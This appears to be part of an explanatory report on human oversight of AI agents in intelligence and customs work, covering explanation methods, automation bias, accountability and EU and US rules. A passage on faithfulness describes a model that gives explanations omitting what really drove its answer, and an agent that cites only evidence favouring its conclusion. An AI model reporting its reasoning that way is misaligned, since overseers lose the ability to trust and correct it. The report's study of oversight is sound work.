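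The rules on uncertainty are harder for an agent to meet. ICD 203 ties words to probabilities: "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. It separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement, and forbids analysts from combining a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence. An agent that reports "80% confident" blurs the two without showing how much evidence supports the figure, which an analyst would want to know. Human analysts have trouble with this too, and a research brief from the National Intelligence University found that agencies use "confidence" inconsistently because the directive did not define its levels.

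*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, concluded that a language model must cite its sources accurately so that analysts can verify what it produces. That conclusion rests on a single interview, although it agrees with the American rules. The study also recommended that analysts get a model's error rates and the origin of its training data, then reduce these to two ratings, one for accuracy and one for the model's past consistency.

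Hughes and colleagues also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented AI findings about a threat to an election. All of them were uncomfortable with models they could not interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. Only a minority asked for more technical detail. These officials receive assessments, so their responses show what an analyst may have to defend rather than what analysts need.

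Explanations can also be too technical. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, an earlier Turing Institute report found that work on explainability tended to focus on mathematics, and recommended fitting explanations to each person's expertise. An experiment in Hood's monograph supports this recommendation. Business analysts and editors at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted errors in a text with help from an AI. Of those who could choose a format, 68.1% took the one with less explanation. The fuller version was a table of statistics for six competing models. Having a choice also seems to have mattered, since 89% of the people who had one finished the task, compared with 45% of those who did not have one.

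*An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, a 2021 conference paper, argues that besides seeing evidence, users should be able to inspect a system's processes and verify its goals and constraints. Explanations are only one source of trust. *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, a 2022 study, found that trust in an AI often depends on other people, such as those who build it or use its outputs. For example, an analyst may trust a tool because a respected colleague helped design it, regardless of what the tool displays.

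Analysts most consistently ask for sources they can check and a record of how often the system has been right, though none of this evidence is a proper survey of what they want.

### One cargo manifest, six explanations

"Explanation" covers several different things. Suppose the factory from the earlier example ships 60 crates of "tractor spare parts", each weighing 25 kg, to a trading company that opened three months ago. The route goes through a port that smugglers often use. A customs agency's AI agent reads the manifest (the carrier's list of the goods on board) and flags the shipment as probable drone engines. The agent's classifier gives the shipment a risk score of 0.80, above the 0.50 threshold for a flag. A language model then writes up the case.

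| Kind of explanation | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | New buyer +0.40, unusual route +0.30 |
| Similar past cases | Five earlier shipments; inspectors found engines in four |
| Contrast | "With an established buyer, there would be no flag" |
| Confidence figure | 80% |
| Cited sources | The packing list, and an engine maker's data sheet with a shipping weight of 25 kg |
| Written reasoning | A paragraph arguing that tractor parts would vary in weight, so identical crates suggest engines |

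**Feature weights** show how much each input contributed to the score. In a simple model that adds up its inputs, the software can read the weights directly. For more complex models, it has to estimate them. One method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the manifest, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages each input's effect.

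Suppose the classifier gives a typical shipment a score of 0.10, a shipment with only the new buyer 0.30, one with only the unusual route 0.20, and one with both 0.80. The new buyer adds 0.20 if it is counted first and 0.60 if it is counted after the route, so its weight is the average, 0.40. The route adds 0.10 if it is counted first and 0.50 if it is counted after the buyer, so its weight is 0.30. The two weights add up to 0.70, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80.

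The analyst usefully learns from this that the score is not based on the crates themselves. But the weights do not show that neither input would have raised a flag alone. The analyst also cannot tell from the weights what is in the crates, since a new company can buy tractor parts through a busy port.

The software finds **similar past cases** by turning each shipment into a list of numbers and looking for earlier shipments with the closest numbers. If even the closest ones are very different, the analyst has a useful warning that the system has little relevant data. Customs officers know the contents only of the containers they opened, and they mostly open suspicious ones, so "engines in four out of five" probably overstates the risk.

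The software produces a **contrast** by looking for a change to the inputs, usually the smallest, that would change its answer. With an established buyer, the score would have been 0.20 and the shipment would have passed. The analyst can then check the company's opening date, and if it is a typing error, the flag has no basis. An ordinary route would also have removed the flag, but a single contrast leaves that out. A contrast is also much narrower than the analysis of alternatives in ICD 203. It shows what would change the model's answer, but the analyst has to judge how well the evidence fits "tractor parts".

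Confidence figures usually come from the last step of a classifier, which turns its raw scores into shares that add up to 1. Developers can test these figures against cases with known answers. If they are well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 shipments given a 0.80 score for contraband contain it. With a language model, developers can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask it the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree.

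A low figure is a clear signal to look harder, but a high one can be out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of models got worse over time as new data drifted away from the data they were trained on. Smugglers who change their methods would cause this kind of drift. The figure in the example also falls exactly on the line between "likely" and "very likely" in ICD 203, so the analyst has to choose which term to use. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025) reports that it is still unclear how analysts use such figures in practice and proposes research on the question.

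To provide **cited sources**, an agent typically searches a collection of documents, passes the relevant extracts to a language model and has it attach one to each claim. Some systems write the claim first and look for support afterwards, which makes selective quotation more likely. Either way, the analyst can check the source. If the agent cites a packing list for the claim that crates weigh 25 kg each, the analyst can open the list and see whether it gives that weight. The check may show that the document does not support the claim or does not exist, but the analyst still has to judge whether the shipper stated the weight truthfully.

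A language model generates **written reasoning** as it does any other text, one short piece at a time, either before or after it gives its answer. Unlike a list of documents, written reasoning connects the facts to the conclusion, so the analyst can look for a weak step. Here the weak step is the assumption that tractor parts would vary in weight. Someone who knows farm machinery might point out that 60 identical hydraulic pumps would all weigh the same too.

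### Checking must be easier than redoing the work

Fok and Weld argue that the explanations that should improve decisions are those that let a person verify the AI's answer. In their example, an AI has to determine whether a maze has a way out. If it only answers "yes", the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the user can check in seconds whether the line crosses a wall, even though finding the path may take a long time.

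The same type of explanation can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. If an AI answers "Ulm" when asked where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the rest of the review is scathing. Feature weights for the manifest have the same limitation as the film review highlight. They describe how the classifier reached 0.80, but the analyst still has to work out whether 0.80 was a sensible score.

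Fok and Weld think a model's reasons will rarely reveal when it is facing a case it can't handle, because it can make a bad decision for a credible reason. For example, a new buyer and an unusual route are good grounds for suspecting a shipment even when the crates contain tractor parts. A model can also give a poor reason for a correct answer. The analyst may then wrongly reject the answer, and even one who doesn't has to do the analysis from scratch.

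Checking an AI's explanation can also show that the explanation is wrong without showing that the conclusion is wrong. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may be another way out. Likewise, if a data sheet turns out to describe the wrong engine, that would weaken the case against the shipment without clearing it.

When an AI compares options, its explanation needs to cover more than the one it chose. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that has to say which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help the user check the answer, but drawing only the path to the chosen exit would not help much, because the user could not tell whether the others were closer. An analyst choosing between drone engines and tractor parts has the same problem. Evidence for engines, however easy to check, doesn't show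 that engines are the better explanation, so the agent should present the best evidence for each.

Fok and Weld admit that their theory may seem self-evident. But it implies that some tasks allow little verification whatever explanation is given, which many designers would dislike. For example, a document can't prove what is inside a sealed crate, nor can an explanation given today confirm a forecast about next year. The best way to check the manifest is to open a crate, and the most useful explanation may be one that helps inspectors choose which crate to open.

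#### Is the check worth the effort?

An analyst may be able to check an explanation and still not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain from a right answer, mostly without being aware of it. If checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues believe this is why so many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one example, an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists the ingredients, but checking the ingredients is about as hard as guessing the total.

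As a rough calculation for the manifest, suppose the agent is wrong in 20% of such cases and each error that gets through adds 60 minutes to the analyst's later work. Accepting the answer unchecked then adds an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes. Redoing the analysis would take 40 minutes and testing every step of the written reasoning would take 35, so neither is worth the analyst's time. Opening the two cited documents takes 5 minutes and saves an average of 6 minutes of later work, even if it exposes only half of the errors.

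If an error instead wastes 300 minutes of the analyst's time, accepting the answer unchecked loses an average of 60 minutes, and even a full reanalysis is better. If an error wastes only 60 minutes, as before, but the agent is wrong just 2% of the time, not checking loses an average of 1.2 minutes, so the analyst has no reason to open the documents.

A better agent gives its analysts less reason to check it, even when its explanations are excellent. That may be fine if an error harms the agency no more than it harms the analyst. But missing a shipment of drone engines harms the agency far more than losing an hour of an analyst's time, so skipping the check makes sense given the consequences for the analyst, but not given those for the agency. An agency can make checks quicker, for example by having the packing list open at the relevant line, or give analysts more credit for the errors they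 find.

The two theories are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. According to Fok and Weld, an agency whose analysts accept wrong answers should look for explanations that are easier to verify. Vasconcelos and colleagues would add that the agency should look at the analysts' deadlines and rewards. Their theory gives more reason for optimism than the view that people inevitably defer to machines, since it implies that people will check more when checking is worth the effort.

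### When the written reasons are not the real ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. The manifest's written reasoning is unfaithful because the classifier flagged the shipment for its buyer and route, but the language model then wrote a paragraph about the weight of the crates. The analyst can see this mismatch by checking the paragraph against the classifier's feature weights. When a single language model produces both the answer and the reasoning, the analyst has no feature weights to check.

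Researchers can test whether a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer by planting a hint. They might give the model the same manifest twice, once with a note saying "previous officer suspected engines". If the answer changes from tractor parts to engines, the note made the difference. If the model then explains its answer only by the weight of the crates, it has left out the real cause. Language models sometimes give such explanations because nothing in how they generate text guarantees that an explanation will include everything that influenced the answer. Feature weights from LIME and SHAP can also be unfaithful, since both methods only approximate the model they describe.

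The objection undermines some hopes for explanations more than others. An analyst who reads the reasoning to predict how the agent will handle the next shipment needs it to be faithful. If the agent is actually repeating earlier officers' suspicions, an analyst who believes it weighs physical evidence will trust it in the wrong cases. Unfaithful reasoning could also hide that the agent relied on something nobody would defend, such as the shipper's nationality.

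An analyst who wants to defend a conclusion about this particular shipment is better off. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation helps to verify the answer. They point out that people often reach a solution by intuition and justify it afterwards, and that the justification can still be sound. The packing list gives the weight of the crates whether or not that weight influenced the flag. If the minister asks for evidence, the analyst can produce the documents without knowing how the agent works.

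This is a good reply for the evidence the agent cited, but the agent also chose what to cite. If an earlier officer's note swayed it towards engines, it may have collected documents that fit engines and passed over an order from a farm supplier. Every citation would then be accurate, but the conclusion could still be wrong. ICD 203 requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information, which they can't do if the agent has left it out of the file. A partial remedy is to have the agent search separately for evidence of tractor parts, preferably without seeing the note or its first answer.

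## The case that a human in the loop gives false assurance

Decision points and explanations both depend on an analyst who looks closely enough to use them. Sceptics doubt that most analysts will, and they think that requiring an overseer anyway can do harm. At its strongest, their argument runs like this:

1. An agent good enough to use is right most of the time, so its overseer has to watch for rare errors, which people do badly.
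2. An overseer who notices an error may have to take over the work, but automation has removed the practice that would keep them able to do it.
3. When the overseer fails, people blame the overseer, so those who built and bought the system have less reason to improve it.
4. A rule that requires an overseer therefore makes a faulty system easier to adopt without making it much safer.

The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others.

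### Watching for rare errors

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate industrial plants because they consider people unreliable, then leave operators whatever tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Citing earlier laboratory studies, Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log is of limited help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

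Bainbridge also argued that an operator can't check in real time whether a computer is following its rules, because companies install computers to make certain decisions faster than a person can and to take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task".

How much of this applies to analysts depends on how they work. An analyst who is on the loop while an agent sorts thousands of customs records is in much the same position as the plant operator. The comparison does not hold for an analyst who has a whole afternoon to read one draft. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

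In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether an automated aid makes people less watchful. Eighty students flew simple simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

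| Average per participant | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | n/a |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Participants followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none. On average, they underestimated the aid's reliability, so blind faith doesn't explain this. Checking an instruction took only a glance at the right gauge, although the joystick task competed for their attention.

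The students with the aid did better overall because it helped them with the 88 ordinary events, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) took the results as a warning about modern cockpits. On these averages, and if people behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped helping only when about one event in five was faulty. The experiment therefore gives little reason to remove automation, but it does give a reason to doubt that the person using it will catch its mistakes, at least when that person is a student answering quick prompts for course credit. In the earlier calculation for releasing an assessment, a reviewer who catches 35% of errors is worth consulting only if the agent is right between about 87% and 97% of the time.

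### Losing the practice

Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only monitored a plant for years may now be an inexperienced one, because manual skills fade without use. A rusty operator may overshoot in both directions when bringing a process to a new level, which a practised operator can do smoothly in a few moves. Operators also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

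Knowledge fades in a similar way. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge thought that classroom teaching without practical exercises was a poor substitute. Automated plants at the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation could not be expected to have. An intelligence agency that adopts agents today may likewise rely on staff who have written hundreds of assessments themselves, and its recruits may never get that experience.

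Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Some came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over manual control to get a feel for what the process was doing. If an agent consults an analyst only at the last step, the analyst has had no similar time to become familiar with the evidence.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is a common example of skill lost to automation. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control back to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, notes that the two junior pilots had flown mostly in highly automated Airbuses, and that lack of practice may have been a main reason they did not recover. But the stall warning also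 stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading, and started again whenever a pilot began to correct the problem, which could have misled a well-practised pilot too. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

This premise is plausible, but the loss of skill isn't inevitable. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. An agency could similarly have analysts write some assessments without the agent, though this would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

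### Who gets the blame

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the accident. Two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

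In another example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo whose own safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber's self-driving mode disabled them. A safety driver was in the car to take over in an emergency. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

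An analyst who signs an agent's assessment could easily end up in the safety driver's position. But blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because investigators had months to trace the fault before the public heard of it, and partly because the technicians could not have known anything was wrong.

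Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. They are also weaker evidence for the second half of the premise, that builders then have less reason to improve their systems. The official inquiry into Three Mile Island emphasised human failures, but it also recommended much more attention to how control rooms present information.

### From overseers to policies

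Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People are generally unable to do the oversight the policies require, and policies that rely on it anyway make faulty algorithms look legitimate. For example, an agency that buys an unreliable tool for screening benefit claims can answer its critics by pointing to the caseworker who approves each result. The agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility for the harm the tool causes.

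Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process and could refuse approval.

The claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms is too strong if it means all people in all conditions, since a catch rate of 35% is poor but not zero. Some of the causes are also ordinary. In a comment to the *Financial Times*, reported in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green said that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. An agency could change that by hiring more overseers. The proposal doesn't depend on the strong claim, however, because it only requires an agency that relies on human oversight to show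 that the oversight works.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in policing, welfare and justice. It mainly binds the provider (the company that develops the system) rather than the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

| Paragraph of Article 14 | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
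| 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse |
| 3 | Measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and its context; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer |
| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies |
| 4(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias |
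| 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly |
| 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output |
| 4(e) | Overseers can interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure |
| 5 | Two people must separately verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it |

Paragraph 4(b) is the most direct response to the sceptics. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text, applies it particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions. But awareness of automation bias may not change behaviour much. Skitka's participants knew the aid could be wrong and followed it anyway. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found training about the bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. On that evidence, an analyst who knows about the bias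 might reject more bad drafts but would still overlook a report the agent never found.

The same experiment is relevant to paragraph 5, which requires two checks. It compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone, and the pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions. However, the pairs shared a screen, and one member of each pair also had to do arithmetic. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on the law, stresses that the two checks must be independent, so a countersignature is not enough. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt if the rule would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

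The Act contains less about the conditions in which overseers work. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum catch rate. *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen but cannot control how many files a day the deployer gives a caseworker.

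Article 14 does not apply yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement. Amendments that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these dates, which also apply to Article 26:

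| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A welfare office that installs a screening tool in mid-2027 could therefore use it for three years before Article 14 applies. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not protect the drone-engine analyst.

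#### Scores that others rely on

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, usually with a right to human intervention. Because of the word "solely", an organisation could escape the rule by having somebody sign each decision. Official guidance that Green quotes tries to prevent this by requiring that human involvement be more than a "token gesture" and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision.

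The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to a woman after SCHUFA gave it a score for how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, each company could say the other was responsible, and the customer would lose the protection of Article 22.

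The ruling answers part of the sceptics' case, because its test covers how much influence a score has as well as whether a person formally decides. It could also affect agents that only give advice, if officials nearly always follow that advice. But to apply the test, a court needs evidence of what officials do with the advice.

### The American rule for weapons

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It relies heavily on work done before anyone uses the weapon, including realistic testing, training, an interface that trained operators can readily understand and, for some weapons, review by senior officials. It doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The directive is closer to Green's institutional oversight than Article 14 is, although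 the department conducts the review internally, without public approval.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military has fielded a system. On this view, an operator can do little about a system that is opaque or easily fooled. The paper recommends certifying systems before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where a system can be trusted and how it is likely to fail.

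### Two air-defence systems, two kinds of crew

An organisation can still influence how crews use a system after buying it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. With either system, a crew can identify targets manually, let the system pick out threats for a person to engage, or let it fire by itself unless a person stops it.

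The Army preferred Patriot's faster automatic mode and made it the default in its 2002 guidance. Critics said that the Army's training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. CSET reports that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, so requiring human approval did not prevent the error.

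The Navy relied more on human decisions. Several sailors took part in identifying each radar track, even when the system could do it automatically, and a training manual warned them that the equipment might malfunction. Yet in 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET, the system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were already fighting Iranian ships and had been warned of an attack that weekend.

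The Patriot crews over-relied on their system and the *Vincennes* crew under-relied on theirs, which suggests that people working with a machine don't always defer to it. But a few accidents fifteen years apart, in different kinds of fighting, are weak evidence of how much doctrine and training mattered.

*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation, tracing both the *Vincennes* and the 2003 Patriot accidents to how the military acquired and developed the systems. It describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the computer lost precision after running for a long time. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. Closer contact between the Army and its contractors might have removed that fault, but better judgement by crews would not have.

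### Conditions for real oversight

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence and reply that it counts against nominal oversight, in which a person has a formal role and a way to intervene but little chance of using them well. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that engineers tend to treat human variability as a weakness to control, although few of their safety measures would work without people's ability to adapt. Removing the overseer would also remove the person most able to handle a case nobody planned for.

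The reply is only useful if outsiders can tell real oversight from the nominal kind. The sceptics' own evidence suggests what to check.

| Condition | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|
| Authority | Whether the overseer can stop a case alone, and how often managers reverse such stops |
| Time | Minutes available per case, against the minutes a proper check takes |
| Information | Whether the overseer can open the original sources and search for others |
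| Practice | How many cases the overseer has worked through unaided in the past year |
| Protection from blame | Who had to answer for the last serious error, and what happened to people who delayed a case by mistake |
| Results | The catch rate on errors whose right answer is known |

Lack of time is probably the easiest problem to check for. An analyst with 300 alerts to clear in four hours has 48 seconds for each. If it takes five minutes to open the documents that an agent cites, the analyst can't be checking them in most cases, whatever the agency's policy requires.

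Protecting overseers from blame needs more care, because an overseer who answers for nothing may stop trying. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied accountability in airline-style simulations where pilots used computerised displays. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may only mean that careful pilots feel more responsible. Still, it would be fairer to hold analysts responsible for making a reasonable check, and the agency and the vendor responsible for errors that such a check could not have found.

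An analyst could have authority, time and good information and still miss most errors, so an agency also has to measure how many errors its analysts catch. Ibrahim and colleagues propose one way to do this, which is to plant known errors. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. An agency should therefore plant only a few errors and tell analysts afterwards which ones they were. It should also make sure that no planted error can reach the ministry.

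## Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Researchers also plant errors to test explanations. They give people advice that is sometimes wrong, show an explanation to only some of them, and count how often each group follows the advice. The explanation helps if people who see it accept less of the wrong advice and no less of the correct advice.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two counts because it can rise even when people get no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a persuasive explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept anything it recommends. They make 7.5 more correct decisions where the AI is right and 2.5 fewer where it is wrong, so their accuracy rises by 5 points. If the AI were right in only 25 cases, the same explanation would lower their accuracy by 5 points. A fall in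 over-reliance isn't enough by itself either, because an explanation that merely made people suspicious would lead them to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

In all the experiments below, people received advice and made the decision themselves.

### What experiments found up to 2023

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so deferring to the AI would not improve accuracy. As Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise the results, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. Accuracy was no higher than when people saw the AI's answers without explanations. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have done without it.

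Explanations also did little to protect clinicians from wrong advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, and some came with a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without a heat map and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The study measured diagnostic accuracy, not how often clinicians accepted the AI's advice, but if the heat maps had exposed the bias, clinicians should have recovered much more than a fifth of the lost accuracy.

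But the type of explanation can matter a great deal. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, guessed either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what someone's profession was. They first decided without help. Later they saw the same cases with the AI's answer and an explanation, which was either a set of feature weights or the two most similar past cases, with the AI's answer and the true answer for each.

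Adding up the published counts for the two tasks gives these shares of correct decisions:

| | Feature weights: alone → with AI | Similar cases: alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 73% → 88% | 68% → 88% |
| AI was wrong | 40% → 21% | 49% → 44% |

When the AI was wrong, people lost about half of the correct decisions they had made alone if the explanation showed feature weights, but only a tenth if it showed similar cases. When the AI was right, they did equally well with either explanation. Nobody saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the study can't show that similar cases are better than no explanation.

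Most of the benefit came when the AI had been wrong on both of the similar cases, which people could see because the screen showed the true answers. When the AI's advice was wrong, people reached the right answer in 20 of 23 cases with this signal, but in only 14 of 55 without it. The signal never appeared when the AI was right, so it caused no false alarms. It would be rash to expect such a reliable signal elsewhere, and the study had only 26 people, but the result suggests that people will reject wrong advice when they get good evidence against it.

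The other success was a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues. People chose which of four exits was the real one, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the software also highlighted the AI's proposed path, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no reliable difference to how many wrong answers people accepted. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong answers. They were also more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting more answers indiscriminately.

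Giving the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right...") was no better than giving no explanation. In a small follow-up, the software turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But the AI's errors all broke a rule that everybody knows, which made them more obvious than an error like mistaking tractor parts for drone engines.

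### Language-model explanations in 2026

Three experiments from 2026 report how often people accepted correct and wrong advice, with and without explanations written by a language model.

The first study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested 240 people who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars but were not dealers. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, using photographs, specifications and advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Three car experts set the correct answers. Half of the participants also saw the model's reasons.

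In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw how certain the model was, as a percentage, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. One group also got an explanation of the verdict and another got an explanation of the model's uncertainty, for instance that its sources conflicted. Participants could either use the verdict or ask for more research. (The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes this experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence.)

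Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam. They chose people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. There were 25 people in each of five groups, which saw one of the following:

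- the answer alone
- the model's reasoning trace, the text it generated before answering
- a summary of that trace
- an argument for the answer, which another model wrote afterwards
- arguments for and against the answer

| Explanation added | Correct advice accepted, without → with | Wrong advice accepted, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a car-price verdict | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
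| Reasons for a fact-check verdict | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% |
| Reasons for the model's uncertainty | 72.8% → 71.4% | 35.5% → 32.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% → 75.0% | 54.2% → 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 60.4% → 66.0% | 54.2% → 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 60.4% → 74.0% | 54.2% → 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% → 67.7% | 54.2% → 46.9% |

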